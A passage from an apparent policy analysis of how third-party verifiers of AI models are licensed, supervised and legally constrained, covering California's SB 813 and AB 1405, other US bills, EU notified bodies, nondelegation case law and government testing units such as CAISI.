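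Relying on complaints is a problem because developers rarely object to a generous finding. In the hypothetical case, nobody would have complained until the hospital's network went down.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a supervisor modelled on the American board that inspects the work of company auditors. It would review some evaluations chosen at random, some with serious consequences and some that had drawn credible complaints. Each review would end in a written decision that the work was acceptable, acceptable with corrections, or materially deficient. The random checks are the most valuable part, because they can catch a mistake that suits everyone involved. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest giving evaluators simulated cases without telling them, an idea from forensic laboratories. The supervisor could plant a known weakness in a model and see whether the verifier finds it.

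In California, each IVO must submit a report every year to GovOps and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods, and describe changes to its application details and to any governance policies or funding that affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years. It does not have to list its findings or say which of them turned out to be wrong. A committee could call a hearing based on the report, but the hearing would start from the verifier's own description of its work.

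### Losing the licence

SB 813 leaves GovOps to write the procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. The agency must consider six grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
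- lapses in cybersecurity

The conduct ground for removal is broad enough to cover a careless verifier whose paperwork is perfect, but it could also give an official a pretext for removing a verifier over an unwelcome finding. SB 813 does not itself guarantee the verifier a hearing. AB 1405 gives registered auditors more protection by requiring GovOps to provide written notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. GovOps can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who lost the power to designate verifiers but may still act against them.

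Suppose the verifier in the hypothetical case was registered and designated, and its test counted as a covered audit. After the attack, the hospital's head of security files a misconduct report. GovOps is not required to investigate, but does so and obtains the test records.

Much would then depend on the wording of the verifier's report, which under AB 1405 must disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess. If the scope was "safeguards against misuse" and the report never mentioned long conversations, officials would have a case against the verifier, but if it was "safeguards in conversations of up to 20 turns", the verifier did what it promised. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and the verifier could reply that none required testing long conversations at the time. So a verifier that skipped work it should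 have done would probably lose its place, while one that did ordinary work in an immature field would probably keep it. That seems fair to the verifier, although it does very little for the hospital.

AB 1405 contains no express power to suspend an auditor, only to remove it after notice. So GovOps could suspend a firm's IVO designation and still have to let it keep selling audits as a registered auditor in the meantime. Neither law settles what happens to findings a verifier issued before it lost its status, even though insurers and hospitals may still be relying on them.

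### The governor's timetable

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved up GovOps's deadlines. The new dates are in a legal summary on Mondaq and in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps publishes IVO application requirements and criteria | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
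| GovOps opens the register of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Unregistered covered audits become illegal | January 1, 2029 | No change |

A governor can tell an agency to finish its rules early but cannot bind a successor or change the date on which a statute makes something illegal. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either new deadline, so the administration of Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will write most of the rules and could drop the faster timetable.

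Newsom's order also asked for recommendations by November 16 on tougher measures, including whether to place independent auditors inside AI companies. The order did not require companies to install an emergency shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the scheme for licensed private regulators, was one of four outside experts who advised on the resulting report. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

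Under these proposals, verifiers would need a state licence, which officials could revoke if the verifier lacked independence or technical expertise. Verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Unredacted findings would improve supervision more than anything in the enacted laws, because officials could spot a test that used only short conversations without waiting for a complaint. The report also suggests that the state itself consider assigning verifiers to companies. The proposals are not binding unless the Legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from December 7.

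### Other states and Congress

Kalkar and colleagues compare the American laws and bills as of October 2026. These measures differ even on whether anyone needs a licence.

| Law or bill | Status | Who admits verifiers | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | No |
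| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No agency named | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody, because the law orders a study | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI, the government's AI testing unit | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, very large developers twice a year |

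Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, which is nearly the reverse of California's approach. Under the Illinois law, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but no agency is named to decide who qualifies. The developer therefore makes the first judgement when it hires an auditor, and officials have no licence to revoke if the auditor does poor work. A developer could perhaps meet its Illinois duty by hiring an auditor that California has designated.

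Connecticut's pilot allows up to five IVOs, few enough that a department can realistically get to know each one and read its work. But officials may hesitate to remove a verifier, because losing one of so few could cut the programme's capacity by a fifth.

Ohio's bill would give the power to an elected Attorney General, as California's first draft did. The Attorney General could revoke a licence if a verifier's independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. California's list of grounds for revocation does not include obsolete methods, which is a weakness because the field changes quickly. A verifier still relying on short test conversations, years after others had shown that safeguards fail in long ones, could lose its Ohio licence without having broken any rule. The bill will lapse unless legislators pass it before their two-year session ends this month.

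As enacted, Virginia's HB 797 only calls for the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and useful. It started out as a licensing bill, and some accounts still describe it as one.

Neither of the two licensing proposals in Congress is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. It would have CAISI license IVOs to oversee the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that if a developer stopped complying or a model posed an imminent threat, the IVO would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in, who could then go to court. The draft would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. The FRONTIER AI Act, which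 has sponsors from both parties, would have the Commerce Department handle licensing and CAISI develop evaluation methods and standards. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

Both proposals would leave licensing to people whom the president appoints, directly or indirectly. That is an ordinary form of democratic accountability, but the White House also negotiates with the companies that the verifiers would check, and it has been drawing CAISI's senior officials closer. Kalkar and colleagues add that a licensing body should not conduct its own evaluations, because that creates a conflict of interest, and CAISI does test models. The draft's best safeguard against CAISI burying an alarming result is its notification rule, under which the verifier would already have had to send the result to state attorneys general. Most of them are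 elected, and some do not belong to the president's party.

OpenAI's plan would let developers hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. Fathom considers this the weakest of the main proposals, but as SB 813's sponsor it has an obvious preference for licensing.

An obvious objection to the state laws is that a company could eventually face different audits, by different auditors, in each state where it does business. The Great American AI Act would address this by overriding some state AI laws. Supporters of state action reply that the federal government has passed nothing to replace them, and Newsom has argued that California's rules could become the baseline for national ones. Ziosi (2026) similarly argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

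SB 813 also tries to limit duplication. GovOps must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. According to the Mondaq summary, such a report will not count automatically, because someone has to check it for gaps. The complaint about duplication is mostly about the future, because Illinois is the only one of these states that requires developers to be audited. It will become much stronger if ten states copy Illinois but each define a competent auditor differently. One advantage of having several licensing authorities is that a verifier pushed out of one state for political reasons could keep working in another.

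### Europe's notified bodies

For decades, the European Union has relied on private organisations called notified bodies to check products such as medical devices and lifts before they go on sale. Its AI Act of 2024 extends the arrangement to some AI systems.

Under the EU AI Act, each member state names at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify, and monitors them afterwards. The state can ask its national accreditation body to do the assessing and monitoring. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it checks and of that company's competitors, and bars it from consultancy that would conflict with its independence. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies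 on other evidence.

The right to object exists because one country's approval of a notified body binds the rest. A company can get a certificate from a notified body in Portugal and sell its system in Estonia, where patients have no vote on the government that approved the body. If a notified body stops meeting the requirements, its national authority must let it respond and can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. If the authority won't act, the Commission can eventually do so itself. No American proposal has an equivalent second level of oversight, although the state attorneys general in the federal draft would come close.

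Europe also addresses what happens to a discredited verifier's earlier work, which California leaves open. Under Article 36, when the authority withdraws a body's designation, it must assess the effect on the certificates the body has issued and make the body suspend or withdraw any that it should not have granted. If the hypothetical finding had been a European certificate, officials would have had to assess whether both it and the verifier's certificates for other developers should remain valid.

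The verifier in the hypothetical case would not have been a notified body, because the AI Act gives those bodies a narrow job. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, like the one in that case. For the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, developers mostly assess their own systems. Outside checks apply chiefly to biometric systems, and even there a developer that follows harmonised standards can usually choose self-assessment. AI inside products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing product checks.

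The system has barely been tested on AI, because notified bodies have little to certify until the duties on high-risk systems take effect. The rules on notified bodies took effect in August 2025, and the duties were due to follow a year later. But the technical standards fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

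Notified bodies have a mixed record with medical devices. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had approved the company's quality system for years, but it had announced its visits in advance. The EU afterwards required surprise visits to manufacturers and supervised the notified bodies more tightly. The stricter rules led to a shortage of notified bodies, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get their devices recertified. Stricter supervision can help catch fraud, but tightening it too quickly can leave too few verifiers to do the checks.

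### Who checks the checkers' work

California may have trouble funding even light supervision of verifiers. GovOps estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405, which required it only to run a register and collect complaints, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). AB 1405 lets the agency charge registration fees, but it can spend the money only when the Legislature appropriates it. SB 813 has no fee provision because the fee power was removed along with the commission.

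Repeating a serious evaluation costs far more than reading a report on it. In a single investigation, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At that price, repeating the investigation would cost 4 to 8% of GovOps's estimated annual budget for the whole register. An official who cannot afford to repeat a verifier's work will mostly check whether its paperwork is complete.

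It is also unclear what standard the official would check the work against. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the California State Assembly in 2025 that AI auditing was costly and still developing. Its members would pay for audits, so it has a financial interest in the complaint, but evaluators largely agree that the field is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult" to build.

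Kalkar and colleagues reply that licensing could begin with what officials can verify today, such as staff expertise and documented quality controls, and require validated methods once they exist. They say the licensor need not be a government body, and cite ABET, an American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees using expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals. Such a body could avoid government salary caps, which matter when the people best able to inspect a verifier can earn much more at an AI company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) likewise proposes a central clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

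Leaving oversight to an accreditor makes it less accountable to voters, who can punish a governor for a bad register of verifiers but cannot punish an accreditor. A reasonable compromise would let a specialist body carry out the technical inspections and have a named public official make the final decision to remove a verifier.

### A licence that developers can ignore

The most serious objection to SB 813 is that the law expressly allows companies to develop or operate AI systems in California without engaging an IVO. California has avoided mandatory verification before. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

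Supporters of voluntary schemes expect companies to join because customers, insurers and courts will favor verified products. That could work for an AI tutor, because a school can choose a verified product over an unverified one. It works less well for the model in the hypothetical case, because the hospital was harmed by other people's use of the model and may never have bought anything from the developer. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract developers that expect to pass, while those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to stay out.

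Fathom itself accepts part of this. It favours compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property. The remaining dispute is over which risks should require verification.

The signatories of the White House accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have until December 31 to hire their auditors, as Stan reported. California's criteria for IVOs are not due until four months later, so the companies will choose their auditors and agree the terms before the state has said who qualifies as an auditor. Those early contracts may influence California's rules, because SB 813 tells GovOps to consider the existing practices of auditors and AI developers when it writes the criteria.

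## Legal limits on giving public power to private verifiers

Under California's voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes its verifier can stop using a verifier altogether. If a law made a private verifier's decisions binding, the developer would probably sue, arguing that the government had given away power it was supposed to exercise itself. Federal judges in the United States consider that argument under the private nondelegation doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the government may enlist a private body only if it is subordinate to a federal agency that has authority and surveillance over its work.

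The rule has two constitutional sources. The Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the president and the courts, which implies that none of them can give it to an outsider. The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process, which a decision by a business rival does not provide.

### Coal prices and telephone bills

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that set miners' wages and hours according to agreements between the largest coal producers and the mine workers. Smaller producers had to comply with terms their competitors had negotiated, an arrangement the Court called "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form."

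Congress amended the law, and the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas, and a private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set what each company owes. The Court approved the arrangement because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because the estimates could not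 take effect without it.

This makes the test fairly easy to pass and limits what passing proves. Officials who approved every finding without reading it would satisfy the Court as long as they could have refused. Bovens would want a forum that questions the verifier. Still, voters would know which agency to blame, which they would not know if the verifier acted alone.

The doctrine applies only to private bodies, and courts can treat a body as part of the government even if its statute calls it private. In 1995 the Court did this with the passenger railway Amtrak in a free speech case, because Congress had created Amtrak for public purposes and the government kept the power to appoint most of its directors. A verifier that Congress set up in the same way would probably count as a government body too, and would face the rules on appointing and removing federal officials instead.

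### Who polices horseracing

The private bodies in the 1940 and 2025 cases proposed prices and made calculations. A powerful AI verifier might also investigate and punish companies. The closest American precedent for that is in horseracing.

In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety for thoroughbred racing, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Authority drafts the rules and the FTC approves them. The Authority, partly through a contractor, can issue subpoenas, search premises, fine people and ban them from the sport. It can also sue in federal court.

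Originally, the FTC could reject a draft rule only if it conflicted with the statute or existing rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because of this limit. Within six weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have since considered the rulemaking arrangement, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, have upheld it.

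The Sixth and Fifth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025) rejected the challenge, while Judge Kyle Duncan's opinion for a Fifth Circuit panel in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) accepted it.

| Issue | Fifth Circuit, June 2026 | Sixth Circuit, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations and subpoenas | Invalid, because the Authority needs no FTC approval | No ground for striking down the law, because the FTC could require its approval by rule |
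| Fines and bans | Invalid, because they can take effect before any review | Valid in at least some cases, because an administrative judge and the FTC can suspend or reverse them |
| FTC review afterwards | Too late to make the Authority subordinate | Gives the FTC the final say |
| Lawsuits in federal court | Invalid, because the FTC has no role in them | Left undecided, because the Authority had never filed one |

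Duncan's opinion focuses on what happens before the FTC gets involved. In one case, private investigators questioned a woman accused of a doping violation and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her for 48 months, and she settled before the FTC could rule. By June 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers while the mayor hears appeals, where anybody would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

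The Sixth Circuit stressed that Oklahoma and its allies had brought a "facial" challenge, an attack on the whole law, so they had to show that it could never operate validly. The judges could easily imagine a valid use, such as a sanction for a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much, imposed without a search or subpoena and fully reviewed by the FTC before it took effect. They also thought the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to restrain the Authority. In September 2025 the Authority itself had proposed a rule requiring it to get FTC approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil suit. Duncan replied that the FTC could not use a rule to change the division of labour that Congress had written into the statute.

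The Fifth Circuit has the better argument on timing, because nobody can undo a search after it happens. The Sixth Circuit can fairly respond that in *Consumers' Research* the Court gave no weight to how readily an agency approved a private body's work. But the FCC had to approve the estimates before they affected anyone, while the FTC does not have to approve a private investigator's visit to a barn beforehand.

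Both courts also looked at FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Duncan noted that the SEC can investigate and sue on its own, remove FINRA's directors for cause, and take away its role. The FTC can do none of this to the Authority. Even with this oversight, another appeals court, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because winning later would not help a firm that had already shut down.

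The Supreme Court has so far avoided the question. On June 30, 2025, it set aside rulings by the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and told those courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits reached the same results as before, while the Eighth had not ruled again by June 2026.

The losing sides have gone back to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma filed its petition in May (*Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The federal government also wants the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC, which is roughly what the Fifth Circuit denied. Gulf Coast Racing, a racetrack company, asks separately whether the Authority's directors needed appointment as federal officers. The Supreme Court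 Report, a website that estimates the fate of petitions, put the chance of the Court granting the company's petition at 28%, against a usual rate of 4.1%. No grant or denial of these petitions had been reported by early December 2026.

### Three designs for an AI verifier

No court has ruled in a case about an AI verifier, so this section's conclusions about AI verifiers are inferences from cases on coal, telephones, stockbrokers and horse racing. Suppose the verifier in the hypothetical case does test long conversations and discovers before the release that the model's safeguards fail. Its legal position depends on what a federal law lets it do next.

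If the verifier can only report the failure to an agency, the law would very probably survive a legal challenge, because the verifier would be giving advice, like the nonprofit in *Consumers' Research*, and officials would decide whether to act. A purely contractual verifier, such as an evaluator embedded at a developer by agreement, carries even less legal risk because the government has not given it any power.

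Two additions could make a reporting scheme more vulnerable to legal challenge. The first is a power for the verifier to force the developer to hand over documents, which would start to resemble the subpoenas that troubled the Fifth Circuit. The agency could avoid this problem by issuing the demand itself. The second is a rule that a favourable report automatically protects the developer from lawsuits. A private firm's conclusion would then change the hospital's legal rights without any official having reviewed it. Congress could argue that it chose the consequence and the verifier merely reported a fact, but the scheme would be easier to defend if an agency had to accept the report first.

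A law that makes the verifier's pass a condition of release is legally riskier. Refusing a pass would keep the model off the market at once, and a successful appeal months later might do little good if rivals had overtaken the developer by then. *Alpine Securities* suggests that a court would take this harm seriously, though a delayed product is a smaller loss than a closed business. A court would probably strike down the law if the verifier's refusal were final, and the law's validity would be doubtful if agency review were slow. The law would probably survive if the verifier only recommended a decision and an official made it. For some medical devices, accredited private reviewers already recommend a decision and the Food and Drug Administration makes it.

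A private gatekeeper would arguably be lawful even without that step. American workplace safety rules have long relied on private laboratories to approve electrical equipment, under an agency that recognises the laboratories and can withdraw recognition. However, those laboratories test products against detailed published standards, while an AI verifier might have to decide for itself how many failures are too many. The comparison weakens as the verifier exercises more of that judgement.

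The verifier's ownership would also matter. If a rival developer held a large stake in it, a refusal would resemble the situation in *Carter Coal*, where competitors made the rules. The Horseracing Authority defeated a similar complaint in the Fifth Circuit largely because the law bars people with a financial interest in the horses from serving on its board. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore protect a verifier against legal challenges as well as biased findings.

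The powers most vulnerable to legal challenge would be those to fine a developer or order it to halt a model. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a federal law letting a verifier use those powers without prior agency approval would be invalid, even if an official could cancel the order a week later. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the law might survive a challenge to it as a whole if the agency could review orders, suspend them and write rules to restrain the verifier. But a developer that had to shut down its model could still bring its own case, and would cite *Alpine Securities*.

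Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could collect fines, would face this problem at the federal level. Their revocable licences would help, since the Fifth Circuit considered the SEC's power to withdraw FINRA's role important, but Duncan expressly declined to say whether even FINRA's arrangement is constitutional. The safest design would have the verifier ask a public official to order the halt. That takes time, and a model that is attacking hospitals can do a lot of damage while the official reviews the request. Congress could require the agency to keep an official on call who could approve a short halt, followed by a fuller review.

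These legal limits mainly protect developers from verifiers that are too strict. The hospital in the original hypothetical was harmed because a verifier was too lenient, so a ruling that the verifier had too much power would not help the hospital.

### Does the doctrine exist?

Alexander Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, argues that no special rule against private delegation exists. Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, thinks judges have run together several constitutional limits, each of which applies to public and private bodies alike:

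- Congress cannot give away legislative power without an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it.
- People who hold significant federal authority on a continuing basis must receive a proper appointment, usually from the president with the Senate's consent.
- Nobody with a financial interest in the outcome may take away a person's liberty or property.

Volokh reads *Carter Coal* as holding that coal companies could not regulate their competitors because of bias, and a public judge paid from the fines he imposed would have been just as objectionable. Volokh also notes that the Supreme Court has upheld delegations to private parties at least four times and has never struck one down under the rule against delegating legislative power.

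Volokh's argument is useful because it identifies particular defects that lawmakers can fix, rather than treating private bodies as generally suspect. If a verifier has too much discretion, Congress can write clearer standards, and if it profits from refusals, Congress can change how it earns its fees. But he also argues that corporations cannot be federal officers, which would be a problem for any verifying firm with continuing power to bind developers. He drafted a brief urging the Supreme Court to take up the horseracing litigation. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* sets out the brief's argument that the Horseracing Authority's directors needed proper appointment because they issue binding federal rules. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument on the ground that the Authority is private.

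The word "myth" has become harder to defend since 2025, because in *Consumers' Research* the Court treated the challenge to the private nonprofit as a separate issue and asked whether the nonprofit was subordinate to the FCC. The Court upheld the arrangement, though, so Volokh's point about the record of actual decisions still has some force. The Sixth Circuit raised a doubt about whether subordination is enough to make a private role lawful. It assumed so only because both sides had accepted the point, and noted that the issue raised "complex separation-of-powers questions". Lawmakers who want a verification scheme to last should satisfy both Volokh's tests and the courts'.

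### States apply their own rules

The federal nondelegation doctrine limits only what Congress can delegate. California or Ohio could therefore give a private verifier powers that Congress could not, as long as the state's own constitution allowed it. The federal guarantee of due process still binds states, so a state could not let a developer's financial rival decide whether the developer may sell its model.

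State courts often limit delegation more strictly than federal courts do. Weldemariam (2026), in *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective*, writes that the Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute for delegating too much to the executive in 1935, while many state courts still require legislatures to settle the main policy choices themselves. In *McCarty v. Arkansas State Plant Board* (2021), the Arkansas Supreme Court struck down an arrangement in which trade groups chose members of the board that regulates farm chemicals, letting private industry representatives exercise regulatory power. A state that let AI companies pick the officials who license verifiers would invite the same challenge.

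Texas has one of the most detailed tests for delegating public power to private bodies. In 1997 its Supreme Court struck down the powers of a foundation run by cotton growers, which could charge other growers for a campaign against the boll weevil. The court listed eight factors, including whether a public body can meaningfully review the private one, whether the private body has a financial interest or special expertise, and whether the people it affects have a voice in its decisions. An AI verifier would do well on expertise but might do badly on representation, since hospitals and patients rarely have a say in how anyone tests a model.

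In 2017 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a provision that measured injured workers' disabilities by the "most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's guides, because legislators had let a private association change the law whenever it published a new edition. A statute requiring AI models to pass the latest version of a private benchmark would have the same weakness. Naming one edition avoids the problem but leaves the law with an outdated test, so it is better for an agency to review and adopt each update.

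California's courts generally ask whether legislators decided the fundamental policy and provided safeguards against abuse. SB 813 would probably meet that test, because participation is voluntary for developers and a state agency decides who may act as an IVO. The November proposals for compulsory verification would give developers stronger grounds for a challenge, though having the state write the baseline standards should help the proposals survive one. No California court has considered SB 813 or the November proposals.

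### Europe's rule about scrap iron

The European Union's own doctrine comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that spread the cost of imported scrap iron among steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a bill from the scheme, and the Court of Justice annulled it. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it could check against objective criteria, but not broad discretion to make economic policy. The private bodies also had to meet the duties that bound the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons for decisions.

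The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval, but the European judges did not think that was enough. They also cared how much judgement the private body exercised before anyone asked for approval. The US Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Consumers' Research*, where the power to refuse approval decided the issue.

The Court of Justice relaxed the rule in 2014. An EU regulation lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when the practice threatens financial markets. The United Kingdom sued, arguing that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court rejected this argument because ESMA could act only if the threat crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately, it had to consult other bodies first, and courts could review what it did. The Court also noted that ESMA,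 unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, was a public body that EU legislators had created.

The older limits still apply, however. In a 2024 case on the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court held that the plan drawn up by the EU's bank-resolution agency became binding only when the Commission endorsed it.

These rulings leave the AI Office, the main supervisor under the EU AI Act, in a secure legal position because it is part of the Commission, which has therefore not delegated anything to an outside body. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, but it decides whether to fine a developer or restrict a model. A private verifier in that expert role would easily satisfy *Meroni*. If the EU later set up a separate AI agency, the ESMA ruling suggests that legislators could let it halt models under defined conditions, but they would find it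 much harder to give a private firm that power. These conclusions are inferences, because the Court has not ruled on the AI Act's verifiers.

Notified bodies are a more difficult case, since many are private firms and their refusal can keep some biometric systems off the market. National authorities designate them, so a doctrine about what EU institutions may delegate does not apply neatly. The AI Act still limits their discretion in ways consistent with *Meroni*: it lists the requirements, makes the bodies explain refusals, and provides for appeals. But it also requires developers to reduce a system's remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The developer makes that judgement first, and the notified body then decides whether it is good enough. Until harmonised standards define acceptable risk more precisely, private certifiers will have some of the discretion that the Court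 refused to allow in *Meroni*.

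## Government bodies as verifiers

A government that tests AI models with its own staff avoids most of these legal problems because it has not given public power to an outsider. However, the politicians in charge of the testing office may also want the developer to succeed.

If a government institute had tested the safeguards in the hypothetical case, politicians would have five main ways to control it. They could use each one to correct the institute's mistakes or to interfere with sound work.

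| Control | Correcting a bad verifier | Bending a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head | Hire someone who knows how to test long conversations | Hire someone who will not look for trouble |
| Removing the head | Dismiss the person behind a careless test | Dismiss the person who reported an unwelcome failure |
| Setting the budget | Pay for more thorough tests | Leave enough money only for a token test |
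| Ministerial direction | Order a retest after the hospital attack | Order the institute to keep a result private |
| Legislative hearings | Make the head explain the gap in public | Harass the head over a finding that hurts a local employer |

A minister who dismisses the director after the attack may be punishing them for a poor test or getting rid of someone who is about to publish a better one. Outsiders can tell which only if the minister has to give a reason and somebody else can check it.

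### A testing centre with many bosses

No statute establishes CAISI, the American government's AI testing unit, so the Commerce Department can reorganise it without Congress's approval. When the department did so in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised in a department statement that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's present tasks. The unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. An office with both jobs has a reason to go easy on American models. The same page features an assessment of a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out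 in June 2026, the month officials reportedly told the unit to halt its public assessments. The timing may be a coincidence, but a government has little reason to withhold unfavorable findings about a foreign rival.

In May the unit agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). President Trump's executive order in June kept such testing voluntary, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order has the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency decide which models count as frontier models (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Developers may then let the government examine a model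 for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.

On paper, CAISSI answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. In practice, the lines of authority are harder to follow. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the unit. Under the October plan, its senior staff were due to report to the same two officials, according to CNA. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which on October 15 began a 120-day effort to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At least five officials therefore have some claim to direct the unit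 or its policy. If CAISSI missed a flaw like the one in the hypothetical case, each could blame another, which is Bovens's problem of many hands within a single government.

The unit has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration hired one and fired him within days, AP reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A director who lasts a few months can hardly explain a year's testing to a committee. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

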